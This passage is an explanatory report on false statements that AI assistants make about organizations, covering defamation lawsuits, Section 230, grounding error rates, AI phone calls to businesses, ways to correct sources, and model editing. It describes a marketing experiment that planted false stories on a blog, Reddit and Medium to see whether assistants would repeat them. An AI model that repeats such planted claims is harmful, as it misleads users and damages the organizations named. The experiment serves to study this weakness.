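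A disclaimer can still help a defendant win once there is evidence about it. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 after the parties had exchanged evidence. The court considered whether a reasonable reader would have been misled and whether the actual reader had believed the false statement. The warnings ChatGPT had displayed helped OpenAI on the first question. Delaware law does not require proof that the reader believed the statement, so the same facts might not be enough for OpenAI to win there.

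Google could have trouble using this argument against Wolf River, which alleges that the only notice appeared after a user clicked "Show more." The notice described generative AI as experimental and advised readers to consult a professional for legal advice. A homeowner comparing solar installers might not read that as a warning that a news-like report of a lawsuit could be wrong.

Publication is harder to prove for an AI answer than for a newspaper article, because different users can receive different texts. Starbuck alleges that one of Google's assistants admitted giving false information about him to 2,843,917 people. Google objected that he could hardly call the assistant a fabricator and also rely on its admission. The objection is strong, because an assistant that can invent a crime can also invent a number of users. Adams let the allegation stand only because the admission could be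 true, and warned that Starbuck might find it hard to prove who had received the statements.

Wolf River is in a better position because it can identify customers who mentioned the false lawsuit, one of whom sent a screenshot. In Munich, Google did not admit that the disputed Overviews had appeared, and the publishers proved that they had with emailed copies and a printout of a later search. A clinic that has only patients' reports that "the AI said so" would have much less evidence to show a court.

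Fault may be the hardest thing for public figures to prove. They have to show that the people responsible for a statement knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, but no Google employee writes an AI Overview. Complaints to the company can help prove fault. Google's legal department had received two letters from Starbuck before the first of the 22 statements in the lawsuit, and Adams accepted that Google's failure to act could count as evidence of malice.

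Notice only partly solves the problem, because the false claims keep changing. Keene alleges that he complained to Google in May 2025 about the supposed life sentence, and that the company privately apologized for an unknown error. An Overview repeated the life-sentence claim in June 2026, but another in September called him a former drug-dealing kingpin. Google knew by then that its system made mistakes about Keene, but a court still has to decide whether that counts as knowing that the new claim was false.

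A private business such as Wolf River usually needs to prove only negligence. It could argue that a careful company would have checked an accusation against its sources, or at least removed it after a complaint.

### Does Section 230 protect AI answers?

Section 230, a 1996 American law, protects online services from liability for what other people post. If a customer writes a false review of a clinic, the clinic can sue the customer but generally not the website that displays the review. The law does not protect a service from liability for information it is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing.

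How this applies to an AI answer may depend on how far the answer departs from its sources:

| What the answer does | Google's argument for protection |
|---|---|
| Quotes a false sentence from a web page | Strong, because another person wrote the sentence |
| Accurately rewords a false web page | Arguable, because the claim came from someone else but the wording did not |
| Makes a claim found on no page | Weak, because nobody else provided the claim |

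Google has a reasonable argument for the second case. Search engines have always selected and shortened other people's text, and a faithful paraphrase adds nothing to the harm in the original. If Google lost its protection by paraphrasing, it could quote the false page instead, and the clinic would be no better off.

The argument is much weaker when an assistant invents a lawsuit. Section 230 still lets the injured party sue the person who wrote the false statement, but no such person exists when an assistant combines several true pages into a false claim. The Munich court was worried about the same gap.

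Wolf River Electric clearly wrote its complaint with Section 230 in mind. It alleges that Google "created and published false statements" and that the statements appear only on Google's platform. Wolf River will find both points easier to prove for the statement about a lawsuit than for the remarks about unhappy customers, some of which may have come from reviews.

No decision in the Wolf River or Starbuck cases settles the question. In Starbuck's case, Google did not rely on Section 230 in its motion to dismiss, and it assumed for that motion that an AI output could be defamatory. The *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026), from the American law firm Katten, describes a related ruling, *Bouck*, in which the court let a lawsuit proceed on the theory that a social media platform's generative AI tools could make the platform a "creator" of unlawful content. That ruling does not bind other courts,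 and the judge only assumed that the allegations were true.

### How strong are Google's objections?

Google's best practical objection is that it can't know the truth about every organization. When a publisher denies working with a suspicious company, Google has no records that would confirm the denial, and a real fraudster could send the same letter. If Google removed every accusation that drew a complaint, people would lose some accurate warnings about scams.

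Checking the sources would often distinguish the two cases. If a consumer association has warned about a company by name, Google can point to the warning. In the Munich case, the cited warning never mentioned the publishers, so anyone who read it could have seen the problem without knowing anything about the publishing business.

The objection is stronger when the accusation does appear in a source. Google can confirm that a reviewer complained about unanswered letters, but not whether the shop answered them. The Munich court required Google to prove damaging claims of this kind, which it cannot do by comparing the text with its sources. Google can reduce the risk by attributing the complaint to the reviewer or by leaving it out, though omission would also deprive users of some true information.

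Google also argued in Munich that liability would make it impossible to use AI in search, but the court noted that Google had given no evidence for this. A maker can at least treat accusations of crime or fraud more cautiously than other answers, for example by showing ordinary links when no source directly supports the accusation.

A maker cannot delete a false AI answer as it would delete a web page, because the system may produce the claim again in different words. A strict injunction could therefore punish Google for an error that it tried to prevent. But the Munich court reasoned that the publishers still needed an order against Google because Google could not promise that the accusation was gone. The dispute is partly about who should bear the risk of a system that nobody fully controls, and Google has more influence over that system than the publishers do.

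### Has anyone won damages?

None of these cases has produced damages, whether for an organization or for a person.

| Case | Latest known stage | Result for the claimant |
|---|---|---|
| Two publishers v. Google, Munich | Interim injunction, May 2026 | An order against most of the claims, and 80% of costs |
| Campact v. xAI, Hamburg | Interim injunction, September 2025 | An order against the claim, and all costs |
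| Wolf River v. Google, Minnesota | Return to state court, January 2026 | No ruling on liability |
| Starbuck v. Google, Delaware | Refusal to dismiss, July 2026 | The case can continue |
| Keene v. Google, Illinois | New complaint, October 2026 | Part of the case can continue |
| Walters v. OpenAI, Georgia | Judgment for OpenAI, May 2025 | Nothing |

The German cases moved faster partly because the claimants sought orders to stop rather than damages. Campact obtained its order 48 days after Grok's post, and the publishers obtained theirs about four months after the first Overview. Neither had to prove that the maker was at fault, because German law does not require fault for such an order. Damages generally require both fault and proof of the loss, and the publishers would have to claim them in separate proceedings.

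An injunction also leaves the organization with some of the work. If Google repeats a prohibited claim, the publishers have to notice it, save a copy and go back to court. Any fine Google pays would go to the state, not to the publishers.

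## How much do retrieval and grounding help?

Retrieval and grounding can remove most errors when an assistant has a current, accurate source that covers the question, and declines to answer when the source doesn't. In one Japanese test, chatbots limited to a curated website gave wrong answers 0–7% of the time and left more than half of the questions unanswered. The same models with no source gave wrong answers 37–40% of the time. Searching the open web helped much less than using the curated website.

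### The steps of a grounded answer

Suppose Hillside Clinic has branches in two neighbouring towns, and a patient asks an assistant, "Can I get a blood test at Hillside on Saturday?" A system that grounds its answers goes through roughly six steps, and each can fail:

1. It interprets the question. The patient didn't name a branch, so the system should ask which one. If it picks the wrong branch, the answer can be wrong even if every later step goes perfectly.
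2. It searches for pages or records. If the clinic never published its blood-test hours, the search may return only pages about other clinics.
3. It selects the passages that seem to fit best. An old notice headed "Saturday blood tests" may match the question better than the current timetable, which lists "phlebotomy, Mon–Fri."
4. It writes an answer. The model may add that no appointment is necessary, which is common at clinics but appears nowhere in the passage.
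5. It checks each claim against its source and removes the remark about appointments. Oumi's finding that links supported only 67% of the claims in AI Overviews suggests that this step is often weak or missing.
6. It answers or abstains. If no supported claim is left, it should tell the patient that it could not find the Saturday hours and give the clinic's phone number.

The check in step 5 compares the answer with the page, not with what the clinic actually does. If the system chose the old notice, "Hillside does blood tests on Saturdays" will pass because the notice supports it. Checking therefore removes fabrications and many overstatements, but it does little about outdated facts or mix-ups between branches.

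### How the errors add up

Suppose a system finds the right page 90% of the time and reads it correctly 95% of the time. When it misses the page, it guesses, and half of its guesses are wrong. The share of all answers that are wrong is:

0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.045 + 0.05 = 9.5%

If the system instead abstains after a miss, only the 4.5% from misreading remains, but 10% of questions go unanswered. A further check on the written answer could, for example, catch two thirds of the misreadings but also block 5% of the correct answers.

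| What the system does | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses after a miss | 90.5% | 9.5% | 0% |
| Abstains after a miss | 85.5% | 4.5% | 10% |
| Abstains after a miss and checks its answers | 81.2% | 1.5% | 17.3% |

For every 100 questions, abstaining prevents five wrong answers and loses five correct guesses. That is worthwhile for a patient facing a two-hour trip, but a maker whose tests don't penalize wrong answers would see its score fall from 90.5 to 85.5.

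If better search finds the right page 95% of the time, the guessing system's error rate falls from 9.5% to 7.25%. The abstaining system leaves only 5% of questions unanswered, but its error rate rises slightly, to 4.75%, because it now answers more questions and misreads the page for the same share of them.

The example assumes that the system can detect when it has failed to retrieve the right page. If half of the misses return a convincing page about the other branch, and that page gives the wrong answer half the time, this adds 2.5 wrong answers per 100 questions. If 3% of the right pages are also out of date, about 2.6 more answers previously counted as correct are wrong. The abstaining system is then wrong about 9.6% of the time, which is no better than the initial estimate for the guessing system.

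### A trusted website, Google results or nothing

*Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots* (Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao, 2025) compared sources directly, using six chatbots built from OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Two answered from the Cancer Information Service, a website that Japan's National Cancer Center writes and reviews, two answered from Google's top ten results, and two had no source. Each chatbot received the same 62 questions in Japanese and an instruction to admit when it didn't know. The cancer website covered half of the questions. The other half came from topics that people had raised on Yahoo! Answers but the website did not cover.

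The error rates below are shares of the questions each chatbot answered, calculated from the study's counts.

| Source | Model | Questions answered, out of 62 | Answers with a hallucination | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer Information Service | GPT-4 | 22 | 0 | 0% |
| Cancer Information Service | GPT-3.5 | 30 | 2 | 7% |
| Google results | GPT-4 | 30 | 8 | 27% |
| Google results | GPT-3.5 | 50 | 14 | 28% |
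| None | GPT-4 | 62 | 23 | 37% |
| None | GPT-3.5 | 62 | 25 | 40% |

The study's summary gives lower rates for the Google chatbots, 6% and 10%, but these cover only the questions the cancer website could answer and include unanswered questions in the total. Much of the Google chatbots' apparent advantage over the chatbots with no source came from answering less often.

On the questions that the cancer website did not cover, Google results do not seem to have helped. The two Google chatbots answered 38 of these questions and were wrong in 17 answers, or 45%. The chatbots with no source answered all 62 and were wrong in 21, or 34%. The numbers are too small to show that searching made the answers worse, and the Google chatbots may have answered a different mix of questions. Nishisako and colleagues suspect that some of the pages in the results were unreliable, but did not check them. The result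 fits the idea that a model given a poor page will repeat its claims.

The curated chatbots never answered a question outside their source, which was correct. But the GPT-4 version also failed to answer 9 of the 31 questions that the website covered. A clinic that installed such a chatbot would see no complaints about false answers, while nearly a third of the patients with answerable questions would have to phone. The 0% error rate is also uncertain because it is based on only 22 answers. A chatbot that got one in eight answers wrong would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 22 right.

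Most of the errors were about medicine, such as naming a mushroom that supposedly works against cancer, but one question concerned organizations, asking which hospital in a district of Sapporo would suit a friend with bile duct cancer. The chatbots without a source named three hospitals, including one whose name the researchers classed as non-existent. Both curated chatbots replied that their text had no information about hospitals there, and one also suggested a cancer consultation centre. That suggestion is more useful than a bare refusal because it gives the patient a next step.

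Both models are now very old, and one person classified most of the answers. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes when answering without a source, but they would still depend on someone having written a correct page.

### GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat is a much larger example of a chatbot with a single trusted source. GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%, and credits the work of GDS's data scientists and better underlying models. The chatbot relied on government guidance from the start, so the 14-point rise reflects improvements to an already grounded system and doesn't measure the effect of adding grounding.

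Experts and automated tools rated an answer accurate only if it met every standard for published government content. Many of the inaccurate answers dealt with only part of a question, so some of the remaining 10% were incomplete rather than false, though GDS does not say how many.

An early version often failed to answer vaguely worded questions, so GDS let the chatbot ask a clarifying question, which addresses step 1. The chatbot now answers 88% of in-scope questions. If the 90% accuracy figure applies to the questions it answers, then of every 100 in-scope questions, about 79 get an accurate answer, 9 get an inaccurate one and 12 get none. Between late March and its official launch in May 2026, the chatbot handled more than 15,000 questions, and GDS reported that it was performing as well as in the pilot. If all of those questions were in scope, about 1,300 of its answers had something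 wrong or missing.

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, which works on tax problems facing people with low incomes, tested the public version and was less impressed. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes three of its questions:

| Question | GOV.UK Chat's answer | The group's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Does someone with £5,000 of bank interest need to file a tax return? | Gave the £10,000 threshold, and noted that other factors could still require a return | Comprehensive and useful |
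| Does giving a house to a sister create a capital gains tax bill? | No | Wrong to rule it out, because the law generally treats a gift as a sale at market value |
| Does someone with a £33,000 pension have to repay the winter fuel payment? | No | Potentially misleading, because the rule depends on total taxable income |

In the third answer, the chatbot failed to interpret the question. A pensioner who also receives rent may have to repay, so the chatbot should have asked about other income. It did point to the guidance later, but a reader who got a clear "no" in the first sentence may have stopped there. The second answer could be expensive, because someone who gives away a house that has gained £100,000 in value could face a large bill with no sale proceeds to pay it from.

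The group found that answers to tax questions were less than 90% reliable, but it published no rate and did not choose its questions at random, so its test can't refute the official figure. Both findings can be true, because GDS's 90% is an average across all topics, and tax rules have many exceptions, which make a short answer easy to get wrong. The average may therefore overstate the reliability of the answers people receive, because tax is one of the topics they ask about most.

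GDS also says its chatbot answers government questions more accurately than widely used consumer assistants. That is plausible, since those assistants can draw on any website, but GDS gives no accuracy figures for them.

### Choosing among 3,971 services

Many people ask which organization can help them rather than asking about a particular one. *HoosierHelp* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on this kind of request, using records from Indiana's 211 directory, part of an American network that refers people to local services such as food banks and shelters. Each model held 240 conversations with users simulated by another model. It could search 3,971 records by type of service, location, opening times, application method, required documents and eligibility, and had to recommend the right service or services from the results.

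Qwen3.7-Max did best, choosing exactly the right services in 67.5% of conversations. It scored 82.5% when a service matched the user's initial request and 52.5% when none did. In the harder cases, a user might ask for a food pantry that opens on Thursday morning when there isn't one. The user would also accept Friday, but mentions this only if asked. The model has to detect that the search returned nothing, ask whether another day would work, and search again with only the day changed. Some models stopped at the empty result, while others dropped too many conditions or lost track of what the user had told them earlier.

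For a real person, giving up at that point amounts to a false denial, because a pantry is open the next day.

The models had the most trouble with users who contradicted themselves. When a user said they were both free and not free on Thursday morning, the models seldom asked which was true. The best model chose correctly in 50% of these conversations and the worst in 10%. With cooperative users, the best score was 85%. In half of all the conversations, the user's first request could not be met, and in a fifth, the user was contradictory. The overall score of 67.5% reflects this deliberately difficult mix, and callers to an ordinary helpline could be easier or harder.

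The 32.5% failure rate on HoosierHelp measures poor referrals, not misstatements about organizations. A model could recommend only records that its search had returned, so it could not invent a charity, and a wrong choice usually meant sending someone to a real service that didn't suit them. Volunteers at a food bank, for example, would still have to turn away a person sent there by mistake.

The test also accepted only one answer for each need, though a human adviser might consider several services reasonable. *Food4All*, an easier test by the same team, used 686 food-aid records, gave users only one need at a time and accepted any of one to three services as correct. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 96% on it, compared with 57.5% on HoosierHelp. Even on the easier test, Qwen3-235B retrieved a suitable service in 94% of conversations but recommended one in only 69%.

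### Records or web pages?

A structured record stores each fact in its own field, such as "Saturday: closed." An assistant that reads one does not have to work out which paragraph is current or whether a sentence applies to both branches. SOCi found that Gemini matched Google Maps perfectly while ChatGPT did not. The finding is circular, but it suggests that a system with direct access to such records can repeat them faithfully. A record can also state that a clinic has no walk-in service, which a web page seldom does, so records are particularly useful against overstatements.

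*PeerCoPilot* (Mo, Raman and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence from an organization that supports people with mental health and addiction problems in New Jersey. The paper's assistant recommends services from a database of more than 1,300 entries that the organization's staff have vetted. Reviewers found correct contact details in 100% of the assistant's recommendations, compared with 56% for an ordinary model without the database. None of the assistant's links were bad, compared with 11% of the ordinary model's.

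In a housing scenario, experts rated the ordinary model's suggestions higher than PeerCoPilot's, 4.4 out of 5 against 3.7, because PeerCoPilot's database contained few housing services. In a health scenario, where the database was fuller, PeerCoPilot scored higher, 4.5 against 4.1. The comparison rests on only two scenarios, but it shows the danger of restricting an assistant to a database with few relevant services, since a tenant could receive an accurate phone number for the wrong kind of help.

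PeerCoPilot handles government benefits even more strictly. A language model extracts facts such as age, income and savings from the conversation, and fixed formulas work out whether the person is likely to qualify. The developers copied these rules by hand from government websites. Unlike a language model, a formula won't leave out a condition, but it will keep applying an outdated income limit until someone updates it.

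Many organizations' rules don't fit into a directory's fields. When Li and colleagues built HoosierHelp, they had to drop 4,126 of their initial 8,787 local records (47%) because software could not reliably interpret the opening times, required documents or ways of applying. Those records often held free text, where organizations put their exceptions. For example, a food bank might open "second and fourth Tuesdays, but call first in winter." If a directory reduces this to "Tuesday," an assistant that repeats the record correctly will still send people on wasted trips.

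The best source for a small organization may therefore be a record that holds the facts that fit in it and links to a page for the conditions that don't. Somebody has to keep the record and the page consistent, or the assistant will retrieve conflicting sources, which already cause errors.

### Phoning the business to check

An assistant can now phone a business when neither a page nor a record has the answer. *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping* (Srinivasan, 2025) introduced a Google service that calls nearby shops to ask whether they have a product, what it costs and whether it is on promotion. According to instructions that Google (2025) has since updated, a shopper searches for something like a toy "near me," answers a few questions about it, and later gets a summary by text or email.

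In *Put Gemini to work for you*, Woodward (2026) announced in November that Gemini's task mode was becoming free in six countries, with some new features starting in the United States. Its calls to businesses are available in all but five US states, according to *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (Rijo, 2026). Meta limits a similar feature to paying subscribers, according to *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* (Bell, 2026).

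Google also phones businesses on its own behalf to keep its listings up to date. One sample script on a Google help page ends with the question, "Can you tell me your hours for the week?" Any resulting change to the listing goes through a review that can take up to five business days, according to Google's documentation on these calls. That is fast enough for permanent hours but could be too slow for a clinic that has to close the next day because of a burst pipe.

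A phone call to the organization can correct outdated information from a web page and supply facts that were never published, but its accuracy depends on who answers. DAC Group, a marketing agency, warns in *Google Texting Businesses to Validate Google Business Profile Information* (2023) that an underinformed employee may take the call. A temporary receptionist who guesses at the holiday hours could put the wrong hours into a listing that thousands of people use.

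*Invoca packages AI agents as Google bills missed LSA calls* (Rijo, 2026) cites data showing that only 52% of calls to home-services firms, such as plumbers, reach a person. The data come from Invoca, which sells AI phone-answering agents and so benefits if missed calls look like a serious problem. Some businesses also refuse to talk to a machine. TechSpot's *Google's Gemini can now call businesses for you* (2026) reports that businesses hung up on Meta's AI agent, Muse, and that Meta then tried using human contractors. *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the contractors had quietly placed some of the calls and that Meta's own staff raised privacy concerns.

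### Does this move the work to staff?

When an assistant phones organizations, it shifts some work from the user to their staff. Whether the total work goes up or down depends largely on whether the assistant reuses the answers. Suppose a shopper wants a toy that each of five nearby shops has a 50% chance of stocking. A person who phones one shop at a time and stops at the first success makes about two calls on average, while an assistant that phones all the shops at once makes five. At two minutes per call, the shops' staff spend ten minutes instead of about four, and at most one shop makes the sale.

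Now suppose that 40 people want the same toy on the same day.

| Who phones | Total staff time at the five shops |
|---|---|
| Each shopper, one shop at a time | About 155 minutes |
| An assistant that phones all five shops for each shopper | 400 minutes |
| An assistant that phones each shop once and shares the answer | 10 minutes |

Sharing the answer would save a lot of time, though the toy might sell out by the afternoon. Google limits the number of calls for the same information, according to its documentation on calls for customers, but the documentation does not give the limit. The first row probably also overstates the savings, because many of the 40 shoppers would never have phoned. The effort of phoning used to limit how many shops a person would call, but that limit disappears when the assistant makes the calls at no charge to the shopper.

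Bookings are harder to share but more valuable to the business. In Woodward's example, retold in Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026), Gemini phoned two car dealerships at once, waited on hold, and booked a service appointment in under five minutes. One dealership gained a customer from a short call, while the other may have spent about as long on the phone without getting a booking.

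Srinivasan argues that calls about stock bring shops more visitors. That is reasonable when the extra sales are worth more than the time spent answering. If a sale earns a shop $15 and two minutes of staff time cost 67 cents, the calls pay for themselves as long as at least one in 22 leads to an extra sale. A food bank or a clinic with a full waiting list has no such gain to offset the interruption.

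Businesses can refuse the automated calls by telling the caller to stop or by changing a setting in their Google listing. The settings separate calls about customers' enquiries from calls to keep the listing up to date, so a busy clinic could accept an occasional question about its hours and refuse the rest. The clinic must first know that the settings exist, and Google warns that human operators may still occasionally call a business that has opted out. A shop that opts out may also lose customers to a competitor that still answers.

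Some organizations now use AI to answer their phones, so Google's automated calls may reach another automated system. Slang AI's *Google Business Profile* (2026), from a company that sells such a service, advises its clients to turn off Google's calls because miscommunication between the two systems can put inaccurate updates on the listing. Although no employee has to take the call, someone still has to notice the error afterwards. Google emails the business when it posts an update based on such a conversation, and the business can then remove it. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google May Call, Text or WhatsApp To Confirm Business Details* (2026) reproduces a message in which Google also warns businesses that it may suspend their accounts if the information they provide violates its content policies.

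## Can an organization correct what assistants say about it?

An organization can often correct an error that an assistant gets from a web page or business listing, sometimes within a day, but only the assistant's maker can correct an error stored in the model's weights.

The first step is therefore to find out where the error comes from. If the answer links to a page that contains the mistake, the organization can try to get the page changed. Backlinko, a marketing website, describes a British company that ChatGPT presented as Australian because a page mentioned Melbourne. The company deleted the mention, and ChatGPT's answer changed. If none of the linked pages contains the mistake, the assistant may have misread one of them or answered from its weights. Asking again with web search off can help tell which, since an error that persists probably comes from the weights.

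### Which sources can an organization edit?

SOCi found that Google Maps provides about a third of the sources assistants cite for questions about local businesses, and organizations' own websites provide just under a quarter. An organization can edit at least part of what appears on four of the five kinds of source SOCi lists, which together make up 73.7% of citations.

Changing the source is usually quick. Google reviews most edits to a business listing within 10 minutes, though some take up to 30 days, according to Google's *Understand what happens to your Business Profile edits*. Google may reject a change it can't confirm. Birdeye, which sells software that sends a business's details to more than 50 sites, tells clients to expect Facebook to update within two hours.

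| Source | Share of citations | What the organization can change | How fast the source changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Maps | 32.5% | Hours, address, phone number | Usually within 10 minutes, sometimes up to 30 days |
| Specialist sites | 26.3% | Its own entry, if the site allows it | Varies |
| Its own website | 23.1% | Everything | Immediately |
| Yelp | 10.5% | Its business details, but not the reviews | Depends on Yelp's checks |
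| Facebook | 7.6% | Its own page | Usually within two hours |

SOCi does not explain how it counted citations. Because Gemini relies on Google Maps, Google's share may well be lower for ChatGPT and Perplexity.

An assistant's errors may come from somewhere other than the sources it cites often. Batteries Plus Bulbs had nearly complete listings on Google, yet ChatGPT often got its shops' details wrong. Assistants cited more than 9,000 outside sources about Seer Interactive, but the company counted only about a dozen that it could influence, such as LinkedIn and the review site Clutch. Some errors also spread between sources. Yelp supplies content to Perplexity and Apple Maps, according to SOCi, so a wrong phone number on Yelp can appear in places where the business never entered it.

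### Claiming a business in ChatGPT

In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Inaccurate Information in Search GPT results*, a user described the frustration of fixing sources one at a time. ChatGPT's search had been showing wrong addresses and listing open businesses as closed. The user found and updated the likely sources, but the answers stayed the same. The user asked OpenAI to let businesses claim a listing.

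OpenAI introduced business profiles in ChatGPT, in beta, on November 10, 2026. A business can claim its profile, manage its information and see how people engage with it, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Businesses in ChatGPT*. Sterling (2026), in *ChatGBP, AI Sidebar, Google Says 99% Use It, Yahoo AI, the Broligarchs*, compares the profiles to Google's business listings. Owners can correct their hours and contact details and see how often ChatGPT mentions them, according to Komando (2026) in *How to claim your business in ChatGPT*. Setup takes about a minute, and an identity check follows.

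Retailers can also upload data feeds with their prices and stock. But OpenAI's *Businesses in ChatGPT* says only that ChatGPT "may use this information" in its answers. An owner who corrects a closing time in the profile still has to ask ChatGPT when the business closes to see whether the correction worked.

Some American online businesses can also create a Business Agent, which answers customers inside ChatGPT using the company's product and policy information and following its guidelines. This gives the business control over the answers, but it also makes the agent much like the company's own chatbot, so a customer it misleads would have a better argument for holding the business responsible.

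### Web pages, markup and llms.txt

Seer advises organizations to state on their websites which services they do not offer as well as those they do. For example, a clinic's page might invite patients to "drop in" to collect prescriptions, which an assistant might misinterpret as meaning that the clinic sees patients without an appointment. Adding "We do not see patients without an appointment" makes the policy explicit. Seer estimates that such a fix shows up in answers within days or weeks, but this is the agency's own rule of thumb.

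Structured data is a set of labels in a page's code that identify, for instance, "9–12" as the Saturday opening hours. Google says its AI answers do not require this markup, although it still recommends the markup for ordinary search results. Google Search does not use llms.txt, a text file that the programmer Jeremy Howard proposed in 2024 as a short guide to a website for language models. Search Engine Journal points out that Google's advice applies only to Google Search, so other systems might still use the file. The file is easy to write, but a clinic has no reason to expect it to correct an AI Overview.

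Google also lets website owners withdraw their pages from AI Overviews, which takes one or two days, according to PPC Land (2026). This is a poor remedy for a misstatement, because if a clinic withdraws its accurate page while outdated directories remain, Google's system is less likely to find the right address.

### How quickly do answers change?

In several small tests, an assistant's answer changed within a week after its source changed. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Gains Local Knowledge Panels* (2025) quotes Brad Brewer, who changed a web address in a Google business listing and saw ChatGPT update "instantly." The reason may be that ChatGPT's local facts closely resemble Google's listing data, as Near Media's *ChatGPT Local Results Now Feature a Knowledge Panel* suggests. That explanation came from ChatGPT itself, so it is weak evidence.

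Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, published an article on his own website that ranked him as the best hot dog eater among tech journalists. Within 24 hours Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking, as he explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He chose a subject that was easy to influence because hardly anyone else had written about it. A clinic that changes its hours, however, has to compete with every page that still gives the old ones.

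Seer's attempt to correct the claim about its account managers is closer to the problem real organizations face. Assistants had mentioned "high account manager turnover" 67 times in three months. The agency found that three of the review sites the assistants cited had no reviews other than the same complaint. In *How AI highlighted the 1 bad review we got in 24 years* (2026), Seer Interactive's chief executive, Wil Reynolds, describes publishing an article that gave the company's staff retention rate as 79.2%. Perplexity cited the article the same day, and after two citations the assistants stopped mentioning high turnover.

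The correction only partly lasted. Perplexity changed how it chose sources, and by February it had almost stopped citing the article. The old complaint about turnover did not return, but the assistants stopped giving the retention rate until Seer republished the article.

The article's effect is also uncertain. ChatGPT and AI Overviews dropped the claim about turnover before they had cited the article, so something else may have caused the change. Seer had also begun asking clients for new reviews as part of the same effort.

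Go Fish Digital's *How We Influenced The ChatGPT Search Results* reports that ChatGPT took about a week to start listing the agency's notable clients after the agency edited an article. Tamara (2025) reports in *Seer finds its footer text influenced how ChatGPT describes it* that altering the short description at the bottom of every page of Seer's website influenced how ChatGPT described the company.

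Marketing agencies ran most of these tests on themselves, and they have good reason to publish the ones that worked. In a larger study with less encouraging results, Seer asked six AI platforms the same questions about the 2026 Winter Olympics every day for nine weeks. Marketing AI Institute reports that AI could still name the favourite as the winner after the favourite had lost. Olympic results appear on a huge number of pages, so a lack of correct sources can hardly explain the error.

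### Can an official page beat a false one?

Mateusz Makosiewicz, an educator at the marketing software company Ahrefs, tested what happens when an organization's own page contradicts other sources (*I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, 2025). He built a website for an invented maker of luxury paperweights and asked eight assistants 56 questions about it. The questions included false assumptions, such as that the company had sold a defective batch.

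Makosiewicz then published an official Q&A page that denied several rumours, and posted three false stories on a blog, Reddit and Medium. When he asked the same questions again, the two versions of ChatGPT cited the official page in 84% of their answers and repeated the planted claims in less than 7%. When asked about a lawsuit, ChatGPT answered that the company had "never faced any lawsuits," as the official page stated. Gemini and Perplexity repeated planted claims in 37–39% of their answers.

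The most effective false account was a Medium article, which five of the eight assistants gave more weight than the official page. It looked like an investigation and debunked some obvious lies before adding new ones.

Search Engine Journal reasonably objects that, on the official page, the company often declined to give details such as its location and number of staff, while the false accounts gave names and figures. The test therefore can't show whether the assistants would have relied on an official page with real figures over the false accounts. It does suggest that an organization takes a risk when it keeps ordinary facts private. A clinic that won't publish its first-visit fee could at least publish a range, so that an assistant has something better to use than a former patient's guess.

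The paperweight company was also new and had no customers, reviews or business listing. A clinic that has been open for twenty years would have more accurate pages about it, but probably more outdated ones too.

### Reporting an error to the maker

Some errors leave an organization with no page to fix. In July 2026 Google published an AI Overview with the false claim that Anna Mae's Bakery and Restaurant in Millbank, Ontario, would close for good on July 31. Google's system had confused it with an Illinois bakery of the same name that was closing. The owner, Amanda Herrfort, learned of the error from a screenshot, according to PPC Land. Customers phoned, emailed and came in to ask about the supposed closure.

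The Illinois bakery's closing notice was true, so nobody had reason to take it down, and Herrfort's own pages didn't mention a closure. She started an online campaign to deny the rumour. She also typed "I would like this fixed please" into Google's AI search, and the reply included an apology and a promise of a correction. PPC Land credits this request with solving the problem, but an assistant can generate such a promise without the request reaching anyone. Her campaign may have helped more, because it put new text on the web for Google to retrieve.

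Google's more formal options depend on where the error appears. Anyone can suggest an edit to a Google business listing, flag it for removal, or send feedback about a Google brand profile, which Google compiles from public websites. For an AI Overview, the options in July 2025 were a thumbs-down button and a feedback form, according to MarTech's *Time to check your phone numbers in AI Overviews*. Complaints can also fail, as they did for the Munich publishers and Wolf River Electric.

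OpenAI has a form for reporting content that may break its terms or the law. OpenAI staff may review a website named in a report and apply filters to keep ChatGPT from relying on it. This could help a lot against planted phone numbers, because blocking one fraudster's site could protect many companies. The form is less suited to correcting a clinic's closing time, since the clinic would struggle to describe the error as illegal.

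Users can also report a message from inside ChatGPT, but the clinic usually doesn't have the message, so it has to ask the patient to report it or try to reproduce the answer itself. The feedback buttons on Claude, Copilot and Perplexity have the same problem. Microsoft also lets businesses claim a listing on Bing, its search engine, which lets them correct some of what Copilot finds.

### Can the maker edit the weights?

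When an error is in a model's weights, the maker could in principle correct just that error. Researchers call this model editing. They find the layer used to recall the fact, calculate a small change to its weights, and apply it.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced a well-known method called ROME in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. To find where a model retrieves the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, they scrambled the numbers that represent "Space Needle" until the model stopped producing the answer. They then restored the original numbers at one point in the network at a time. Restoring them in the middle layers, at the end of the name, was especially effective at making the model answer "Seattle" again.

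Part of such a layer works a little like a lookup table. A matrix W takes a list of numbers k, which represents the subject, and returns Wk, which carries what the model recalls about it. Suppose k* represents Hillside Clinic and v* is the output that would make the model answer "by appointment only." A simplified version of the edit is:

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*) k*ᵀ ÷ (k* · k*)

For Hillside, the new matrix returns Wk* + (v* − Wk*), which equals v*, so the edit works. For another subject k, the output also shifts, by this amount:

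(v* − Wk*) × (k* · k) ÷ (k* · k*)

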